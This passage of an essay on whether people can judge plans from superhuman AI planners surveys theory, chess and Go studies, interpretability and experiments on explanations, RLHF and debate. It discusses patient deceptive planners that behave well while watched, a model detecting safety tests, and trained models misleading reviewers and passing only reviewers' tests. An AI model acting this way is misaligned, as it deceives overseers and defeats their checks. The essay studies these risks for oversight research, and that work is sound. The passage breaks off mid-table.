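Suppose that a planner is completely reliable and its reviewers rightly trust it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that such a planner still can't solve every problem that people can. They define three properties:

- Accurate: the system either answers a problem correctly or abstains. It never makes a false claim.
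- Trusted: everyone in some group of people assumes that the system is accurate. They may base this on proofs, tests or both, and they may be wrong.
- Capable of human-level reasoning: whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

No system can be accurate, trusted and able to solve every problem that people can solve. In planning, the task is to find moves that lead from a starting state to a goal, or to show that no such moves exist. For any deterministic planner that is accurate and trusted, there is a planning problem on which it answers "don't know", even though people have a short proof that the goal can't be reached.

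The proof adapts Alan Turing's argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Let A be the planner, and let D be a program that queries A about whether D will halt. If A outputs "it will never halt", D halts at once; otherwise, D runs forever.

1. If A answered that D will never halt, D would halt and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore can't give this answer.
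2. Since A doesn't give it, D runs forever.
3. The answer "it will halt" would also be false, so A can only say "don't know".
4. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow these steps and conclude that D never halts.

This becomes a planning problem if the states are the stages of D's computation, each move is one step of D, and the goal is for D to halt. No sequence of moves reaches the goal, which people who trust A can prove but A can't report.

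A could reason the same way, but if it reported that D never halts, D would halt. People have the advantage only because D's behavior doesn't depend on their answer. Developers could build a new planner that handles D correctly, but they could then write another program that defeats the new planner in the same way.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that check whether programs will enter harmful states, provided the system itself always halts and never enters such a state. They also replace the accuracy requirement with a weaker one, calibration, under which any probability the system states must be within 0.25 of the true one. For any calibrated system that always halts, some program provably halts at least 99% of the time, yet the system always abstains on it.

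This implies little for someone reviewing an ordinary plan. The proof needs a problem built around the planner, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system with this limit could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that self-referential problems may become plausible for general-purpose systems. Even then, the planner would fail by answering "don't know", which is much safer than proposing a harmful plan.

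The theorem also can't be used to check whether reviewers' trust is justified, because trust is one of its assumptions. It does rule out a developer's combined promise that a system is never wrong, that people can rely on this, and that it can solve every problem they can.

### Whether checking is easier than generating

One reply to the pessimists is that people can often check work they couldn't have done. A reader can follow a mathematical proof they would never have found, and a customer can test software they couldn't have written. Computer scientists study a formal version of this difference between checking and solving. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, and most experts believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly.

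In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) attributes a strong version of this reply to Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who posed the diamond problem. On Wentworth's reading, Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, which would let people delegate a great deal to AI, including AI safety research.

Wentworth thinks this is wrong, because people often don't know what to check. He believes that if he investigated an ordinary object in his house, such as a refrigerator or a desk chair, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and was worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to correct them. He gives several other examples:

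- A product needs 100 workers to do their parts correctly, and it fails. One worker can't tell, even afterwards, whether their own part was at fault.
- A reader of a biology paper can look for signs of manipulated data but can't tell from the paper alone whether its main result is true.
- A customer could ask for a formal proof that a contractor's code does what they want, but stating exactly what they want may take as much work as writing the code.

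Commenters on the post reasonably objected that a buyer only needs to choose well in the time they have, even though anyone with enough time could find a way to improve almost any product. They also pointed out that people gain enormously from delegating work that they check imperfectly. Wentworth agrees that his view is testable but says testing it would be costly, and he offers no systematic survey.

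Another commenter divided work that is hard to check into two kinds. In one, the reviewer knows they are unsure and can reject the work or ask for an explanation. In the other, they feel sure but have overlooked something. Only the second is very dangerous, and the commenter expected it to be rare with a good reviewer.

The pessimists can answer that errors reviewers miss may not be rare when a planner seeks approval. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before another mathematician found the error, and Kempe wasn't trying to fool anyone. A planner that searches many plans for one that reviewers will accept is more likely to find one with an error they overlook. Reviewers could reject everything they don't fully understand, but they would then lose many of the plans they wanted a superhuman planner for.

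How much easier it is to check work than to do it depends on the task and on who did the work. People check well when they know what conditions a correct answer must meet and can test for them themselves. Checking has less of an advantage when they would need the planner's knowledge to decide what to test.

### Checking only for harm

Reviewers may not need to understand how a plan works if they can find out whether it does harm. Christiano and colleagues argue that if an honest reporter said the vault footage didn't show what was happening in the room, the owner could reject the plan without knowing how the tampering worked. Similarly, the thirteenth-century owner of an air conditioner could feel that the air was cold without understanding why.

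Yudkowsky says that an AI is much weaker than humans in a domain if people can fully understand all the effects of its actions beforehand. Even if that is true, his argument as he states it has a serious weakness, because reviewers don't need to fully understand all of a plan's effects to approve it. By Leveson's standard, a reviewer's process model needs only to be complete enough to keep the plan within its safety constraints.

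One answer from pessimists is that the reviewer still needs a trustworthy measurement. Yudkowsky points out that nobody knows what a webcam would have to show to guarantee that people outside its view were safe. The vault's owner could install more cameras and point them at one another. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are a good precaution, but worry that a sophisticated enough plan could defeat them all. They also don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect themselves from their own AI.

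Second, the reviewer has to know which harms to look for. When manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants, people could check whether they were poisonous or flammable, but nobody knew to check whether they would damage the ozone layer. Similarly, a plan that works through an unfamiliar mechanism may do harm in ways the reviewer doesn't know to check for.

These answers are strongest for the plans that concern Yudkowsky, which are vast, irreversible and based on knowledge that people lack. The answers are weaker when people can independently name and measure a plan's likely harms, even if they cannot follow its reasoning.

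### Evidence about the planner

If reviewers have to rely on trust, they can still have good reasons for it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* observes that people who write a superhuman chess program cannot predict its exact moves. As the program improves, they become more sure that it will win, even though its next move becomes harder to predict.

In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched through possible games. This gave them good reason to believe that its moves would be aimed at winning and would be effective.

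Yudkowsky accepts that people can justifiably trust a system whose choices they can't predict, but he doubts they have similar grounds for trusting a powerful learned system. Deep Blue's programmers designed its search and objective themselves, whereas the developers of a learned planner mostly observe its behaviour. A deceptive planner could behave well while they watched.

A track record is useful evidence only if a bad planner would have produced a worse one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer gives a new planner a 50% chance of being honest, a 40% chance of being dishonest and careless, and a 10% chance of being dishonest but patient. Each plan has a 10% chance of exposing a careless planner, while a patient one will behave well until the stakes are high.

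After 30 plans without a problem, the reviewer should put the chance that the planner is honest at about 81%. The record almost rules out a careless planner but is no evidence against a patient one, so the figure can't rise above 50/60, or about 83%, however many good plans follow. In the reservoir example, the engineer needed to be about 95% sure the planner was honest before approving a plan when a dishonest one could cause a loss of 1,000 units.

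Developers could raise the stakes gradually, which would expose some dishonest planners while limiting the damage from early misbehavior. But Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only once an AI is capable enough to succeed against its operators, and a patient planner would wait until then. To justify trust beyond that point, reviewers would need evidence that such a planner couldn't fake, perhaps from the internal calculations that produce its plans.

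## Whether a planner's knowledge can be put in the reviewer's terms

Suppose researchers find something that a superhuman planner knows and the best human experts don't, and they try to teach it to those experts. If the experts can then use it to judge new plans, it becomes more plausible that reviewers and planners can be brought to agree. If the experts can only copy the planner's choices, or if most of the planner's advantage can't be taught, reviewers will have to take many of the plans they most want on trust.

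A planner may have some knowledge that can be put in the reviewer's terms and some that can't, so a single success or failure can't settle the question. The most direct evidence comes from chess and Go, where programs have outplayed the best people for years.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. It still acquired much of what human players know. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the program's activations, the numbers its neural network computes when choosing a move.

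A reviewer of superhuman plans also needs concepts that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), an earlier version of which was the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

They treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's activations. In each position, the program explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it rated best with others it rated worse, and looked for a direction v that satisfied this condition at every move:

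v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the best continuation and z⁻ for those along a worse one. A direction that meets the condition represents something that is present at least as strongly throughout the best continuation as in the worse one. The inequality is reversed when a plan works by preventing something. The researchers favoured directions that drew on few activations, to minimise the irrelevant information in each.

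Many of the resulting directions stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- Teachability: They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- Novelty: They checked whether a concept could be reconstructed more accurately from the activations produced by AlphaZero's games than from those produced by grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

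Fewer than 2 in 100 concepts survived both filters. The rest weren't necessarily beyond human understanding, since many were probably familiar or useless. Passing the teachability test also didn't guarantee that a person could learn the concept, because the "student" in the test was another version of AlphaZero.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

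| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where a black pawn drove it back to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which was the benefit of the seemingly pointless detour. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That trade normally loses, and it would have lost here too if the pawn had not advanced, but the weakness left White better. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

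Strong players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but the way AlphaZero combined such ideas surprised the grandmasters. The researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for this concept had in common, and they warned that their own descriptions might not capture it. The grandmasters seem to have learned something from the puzzles even though nobody could fully put it into words.

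With only four players and no control group, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier for them. A player who starts with no correct answers can't get worse, and the fourth grandmaster gained only one correct answer. A control group could have studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers made that comparison only for the neural network student, which learned faster from examples of a concept than from random positions. They describe the human study as a proof of concept.

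The study also always counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, so a grandmaster who had learned one of the program's mistakes would have scored higher too. A reviewer has to recognise the planner's bad plans as well as its good ones. A better test would mix AlphaZero's real plans with subtly flawed ones and ask the grandmasters to tell them apart.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

Evidence from Go covers far more players. In 2017, a version of the program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to none. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports Ke saying that people had spent thousands of years improving their tactics, and then computers told them they were completely wrong. Go experts had shared false beliefs, as the staff at Shell Moerdijk had.

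*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, the study used the superhuman program KataGo to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with KataGo's choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

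Players could have improved just by memorising the programs' opening moves. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved as well.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence found in no earlier game. Players could hardly have memorised answers for such positions, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
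- Players gave better replies when an opponent had just departed from the program's choices.
- Human play also became more original. This remained true when the researchers added 600,000 moves by a program to the records, placing them just before the point when superhuman programs appeared.

Their estimates also show that players handled the unfamiliar better after the programs appeared. The move that first made a game differ from earlier games had been worse than other moves by about 0.61 percentage points of winning chance, and that difference fell to about 0.09 points.

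Memorisation therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it probably contributed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a superhuman program, and suggests that they are copying its solutions.

A comparison of play before and after 2016 can't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives some evidence that they did, using a comparison the chess study lacked. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to a publicly available superhuman program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

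According to *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of Go players' moves levelled off less than two years after a free program came out in 2017, at about two percentage points above the old standard. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones, which may be awkward for organisations that leave final approval to senior staff. The best programs remain far ahead of human players. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, while no human has exceeded 3,900.

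The results from both games give some support to those who expect agreement, because experts can learn from a superhuman program and apply what they learn to new positions. But they can't learn enough to match it, and some of its plans will still depend on knowledge they lack.

### Recovering a model from behaviour

Teaching requires the planner to have a model that researchers can find. The good regulator theorem (1970) is often cited as proof that any effective controller must contain a model of what it controls. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that the theorem proves much less, because its "model" could be a rule that takes the same action in every state. They prove a stronger result for agents that can pursue many goals.

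The assumed environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe completely. Every state can be reached from every other, the probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent always has at least two actions. Given a goal, the agent chooses its actions without randomness. The goals can be sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

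Anyone can work out approximately how the environment behaves by giving such an agent goals and watching its choices. Suppose the engineer at the reservoir wants to know how reliably a gate opens. They ask the planner to choose between getting the gate to open at least 70 times in 100 attempts and having it open fewer than 70 times. A competent planner picks the likelier goal, which shows whether the gate's reliability is above or below about 70%. Repeating this with other thresholds narrows the estimate.

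If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The error limit falls as the agent manages longer goals or fails less often. With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But an agent that is good only at immediate results doesn't need one, and the researchers prove that nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

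They also tested a simplified version of the method on trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's main assumption didn't hold. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to reach more distant goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

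### Why a recovered model may not help the reviewer

The method produces a table of probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. For the 20-state environment, the table has 2,000 entries. A reservoir described by 30 yes-or-no facts would have more than a billion states. A computer could use a table for the reservoir to check a plan, but nobody could learn how the reservoir works by reading it.

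Someone also has to name the states before asking the agent to reach them. If the planner relies on an unnamed pattern in the weather data, the engineer can't set a goal that refers to it. Model reconciliation has the same problem.

A planner can also meet the theorem's requirements without having learned about a rare danger, even one that could matter most to the reviewer. Suppose a reservoir bank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sliding. With goals of 51 steps and δ at 0.1, the recovered probability could be anywhere between zero and nearly 8 in 1,000.

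The theorem also assumes that the agent competently pursues whatever goal it receives. A dishonest planner that recognised the engineer's questions could choose badly on purpose, and the error limit would no longer apply. Even when the limit applies, the recovered model describes the environment, not the planner's objective. Richens and colleagues caution that the theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model or what it can be said to know.

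They suggest that recovered models could be used to verify the safety of plans, which might help people write models of domains they don't understand. But a model recovered from the planner's choices is not independent of the planner. The theorem makes it more likely that a capable planner has a model to find, but it doesn't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to get an honest account of what the planner knows in terms people understand.

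### Reading a language model's internal representations

Researchers can also look for knowledge in a system's activations, often by training a probe, a small program that predicts a feature chosen by people, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied. Richens and colleagues point out that the knowledge may lie partly in the probe, and that a probe may need retraining when the system changes. They also cite 2025 research suggesting that some agents plan ahead even though their designers gave them no explicit model to plan with.

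Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that doesn't need labelled examples. A language model processes tokens (words or parts of words) through a series of layers. The researchers calculated how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the tokens the model produced then or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. From this, the lens produces a ranked list of words the model is disposed to use, including words that never appear in its answer.

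Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these representations to thoughts that people can describe and reason with, rather than to the unconscious processing that controls posture or breathing. The researchers tested the lens mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In one test, the model had to write a second line to rhyme with one ending in "night". Before the model wrote the line, the lens listed "fight", and the model ended the line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the internal representation of "fight" with that of "light", the line ended with "morning light". The replacement changed an earlier word as well as the rhyme, so the lens had found part of a plan that the model was using.

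The lens can also reveal steps in the model's reasoning. When the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens but not in the text. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from eight to six. In a test of 50 such questions, similar replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

The lens is especially useful for a reviewer's model of the planner. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, which suggests that the model had detected the test. Suppressing these representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that had not otherwise appeared. A reviewer might therefore be able to use the lens to see that a patient, dishonest planner has detected that it is being watched.

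The lens can't show that something is absent from a plan. The readable representations accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, and some processing bypassed them. For example, the model could continue a passage with line breaks in roughly the right places, which requires keeping track of line length, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the length directly. A planner could routinely use a fact without it appearing in the lens.

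The basic method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. It produces a list of words without showing how they are related. At the reservoir, "campers" and "flood" might appear because the plan would flood the campsite or because it was designed to avoid flooding it. The engineer would have good reason to ask about the campers but couldn't approve or reject the plan from the list alone.

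Gurnee and colleagues could check their readings because they already understood the tasks. They knew how many legs a spider has and could see whether a rhyme had changed. Nobody would have this advantage with a plan that relied on knowledge people lack. The lens also works best on knowledge that already has a name, whereas the chess researchers were looking for concepts that didn't. A reviewer of superhuman plans would need both kinds of method, and no one has yet combined them to test whether people can judge such plans.

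The experiments on Claude also come from the company that develops it. An outside article, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an openly available model. The reproduction is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't test the broader claims about finding hidden intentions.

### How planning differs from chess and Go

Chess and Go are a demanding test in one respect. Players already know the rules and can see the whole board, so they can catch up only by learning to judge positions better. The improvement among Go players is therefore encouraging.

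In most other respects, the games make learning easier. Their rules are complete and never change, whereas the engineer at the reservoir may not know about a weakness in the banks, and clearing a forest upstream can change how fast the river rises. A chess program's objective is also known, so a grandmaster who studies a strange move can assume that its purpose is to win, while the engineer can't assume that he knows the purpose of a strange plan.

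Games also end with a clear result, so a Go player who misunderstands a program's idea can try it, lose and study the position again. But a plan for the reservoir may save the town and damage farmland, and people may disagree about whether it succeeded. If the engineer rejects the plan, the engineer may never find out what it would have done.

Finally, trials in games are quick. It takes about 2,500 games to tell, with reasonable confidence, a move that wins 52% of the time from one that wins 50%, and a program can play those games against itself. With one serious storm a year, 2,500 trials at the reservoir would take 2,500 years. A simulator could run them much faster, but its results would be misleading if it contained the same mistake about the river as the engineer's process model.

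## Whether feedback supplied by the planner can correct the reviewer

A planner's explanation of its own plan takes almost no effort to produce and reaches the reviewer before the decision, but it is the least independent feedback a reviewer can get, because the planner writes all of it.

The three views predict different effects of explanations. If explanations can bring reviewers and planners to agree, people who read them should accept more good plans and reject more bad ones. Those who want to check plans against a written model would expect an explanation to help only where it makes a testable claim. Pessimists would expect explanations to raise acceptance of good and bad plans alike, and more so as planners improve.

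Experimenters can compare these predictions by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers and recording how often they accept each kind. An explanation is informative if it widens the gap between the two rates, and only persuasive if it raises both equally.

### Reading the rationale with the code

An AI agent that changes a company's software usually submits the new code with an explanation of what it is for. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues describe a risk they call rationale-anchored review. The reviewer reads the agent's rationale before or alongside the code and then confirms the stated intent instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues don't think giving reviewers more time would solve the problem, because a careful reviewer would still start from the agent's description.

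The engineer at the reservoir could make the same mistake with a plan described as "a short release to make room for the storm". They might check that the release is short and that it makes enough room, but not whether anyone is camping below the dam.

Carlucci and colleagues identified this pattern with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which is used to find harm that can arise from ordinary variation in people's work when nothing has failed. The method calls for direct observation, but they did not observe any reviewers. They worked from developers' public documents and used a language model to suggest candidate patterns. Only the developers have the data to show how severe the effect is in practice.

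The same analysis gives two reasons why a rationale might strongly influence a reviewer. Automated monitoring of an agent's work may finish only after the reviewer has accepted the code, so the reviewer has little other evidence to judge it by. The agent's tests and documentation also accumulate in the codebase, where reviewers later use them as a standard for judging new work. A passing test can look like independent feedback even when the agent wrote it.

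Withholding the rationale also has drawbacks. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports practitioners' complaints that AI-written code often arrives with no design rationale and nobody to ask, which they say makes reviews slower, less effective and more draining. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom reported less initial trust in AI-authored changes than in human ones. They wanted credible validation and a person accountable for the change. Both findings are based on reviewers' opinions, so they don't show how well anyone reviews.

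Reviewers could judge the code first and read the rationale afterwards. They would still get the information, and the rationale might anchor them less, but this needs testing. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), researchers have yet to evaluate how rationale records, among other kinds of evidence, affect reviews of AI-written code.

### Explanations and acceptance

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran controlled experiments on simpler tasks to test whether explanations could help a person and an AI do better together than either could alone. They used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026).

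*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The experiment varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones.

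This difference fits the distinction between dependent and independent feedback. A language model chooses its sources but usually doesn't write them, so a reader can follow a link and find that the page doesn't support the claim. This protects the reader only partly, because a model can cite a misleading source or leave out a better one.

Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This result is weaker evidence than the comparison of sources, because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and those had arisen naturally. A better planner would also be less likely to give reviewers this cue.

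Palod and colleagues tested which kinds of explanation help people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants.

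| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| A summary of the model's written reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

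The researchers conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support only part of this. One-sided arguments increased acceptance of wrong answers, and two-sided ones reduced it most. But the full written reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, and it widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as much as two-sided arguments did. With only 200 judgements in each condition, many of these differences could be due to chance.

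Participants judged the AI's answers less accurately when they felt they had understood its reasoning. When they said the full reasoning had helped them see how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they judged 66.7% correctly. A reviewer may therefore need to be more careful when a planner's reasoning seems helpful.

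Half of the answers in this study were wrong, but a superhuman planner would presumably be right much more often. Suppose a planner submits 1,000 plans, of which 950 are good, and reviewers accept plans at the rates in the table. With one-sided arguments, they approve about 703 good plans and 29 bad ones. With two-sided arguments, they approve about 643 good plans and 23 bad ones. One-sided arguments are therefore better unless a bad plan does more than about 11 times as much harm as a good plan does good. A bad plan might well do that much harm when the decision is about a release that could flood homes.

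This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a planner they knew to be reliable, though they might accept even more of its plans. But it shows why an organisation that measures only how many decisions are correct could favour persuasive explanations even if they lead reviewers to approve dangerous plans more often.

Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* quotes a meta-analysis of more than 300 effect sizes, which found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. Explanations may still change how often people accept the AI's answers, because gains on right answers and losses on wrong ones can cancel out in the average. Reviewers may also differ. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that people's attitudes to AI are a better predictor than their demographics of how well they detect its errors,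 and that favourable attitudes increase over-reliance.

### Models trained to convince

The models in these experiments were not trained on the participants' approvals. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of training a model to win approval. It compared people's judgements of outputs from two small language models before and after RLHF, which rewards a model for outputs people prefer.

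In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

Training on the reading task used two alternative reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated users' general preferences between chatbot answers. Approval rose, although neither these rewards nor the one used for programming made the trained model much more accurate.

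| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reading task has two possible answers, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. In one case, reviewers who read the trained model's arguments did worse than that.

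Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and such contradictions helped the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. The reviewers used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so less effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

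The programming result illustrates why a reviewer's own tests are a much weaker check if the planner's training has taught it what reviewers usually test. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. In one example from the main study, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, and it was easier to read and the reviewer could quickly locate the error.

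Looking inside the model didn't solve the problem. Wen and colleagues adapted a type of probe that had almost perfectly detected deliberately planted flaws in another model's code. On their own trained model, the adapted probe did little better than chance.

#### The dispute over the training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind these experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this study shows ordinary training doing so. On the reading task, they found two serious problems:

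- The reward program saw the question, the answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. It could reward an argument for sounding right but had no means of checking it.
- The model saw only a short extract from the passage. In about 86–88% of cases, the extract didn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

The critics reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward program. They also used a newer language model and had it reason in writing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original setup had produced no improvement. When they brought back the problems with missing information but kept the newer model, it learned little, though it no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the study with human reviewers or rerun the programming task, where they had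 also found truncated problems.

In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original researchers say that many developers truncate inputs. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward program on purpose, because people with little time can't check long texts either. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended. The critics answer that the original paper mentioned neither choice.

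The critics' objection is convincing for ordinary training. The human results still show that reviewers do badly against a model that has learned to satisfy a judge who can't check the facts, and reviewers of superhuman plans may be in that position. But a superhuman planner might win approval by being right, because it could often find the right answer, which the model in the original study usually couldn't.

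Both sides' results suggest that what the judge can check matters. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong. The theory of partial observation likewise implies that training rewards a false appearance when the evaluator can't observe what it hides.

### Debate and critique by a second AI

If the planner can persuade a reviewer on its own, a second AI could argue the other side. In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems defend opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is right in half the cases.

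Consultancy is a severe test of one-sided explanation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. This fits the pessimists' prediction, although an honest planner would not argue for wrong answers half the time, as the consultants did.

#### Information that the judge lacked

Many of the early gains from debate came when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Carro, Mester and colleagues review this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the text was hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further.

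This was an encouraging result for debate, but some of the benefit may have come from the debaters passing on facts from the text. If two AIs argue about a maintenance log that the engineer hasn't seen, the engineer may learn from them that a gate has jammed, but reading the log would be a more reliable way to find out.

Debate helped less when the judge could see as much as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that it didn't consistently beat having AI judges answer directly. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A planner's critic therefore needs to know something the reviewer doesn't, either from extra data or greater ability.

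#### The effect of opposition

Comparing debate with consultancy shows more clearly what opposition adds, because the same kind of AI advises the judge in both. Two recent studies made this comparison with human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and chose judges so that about half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

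| Claims | Help for the judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | One consultant | 61.4% | 60.0% |
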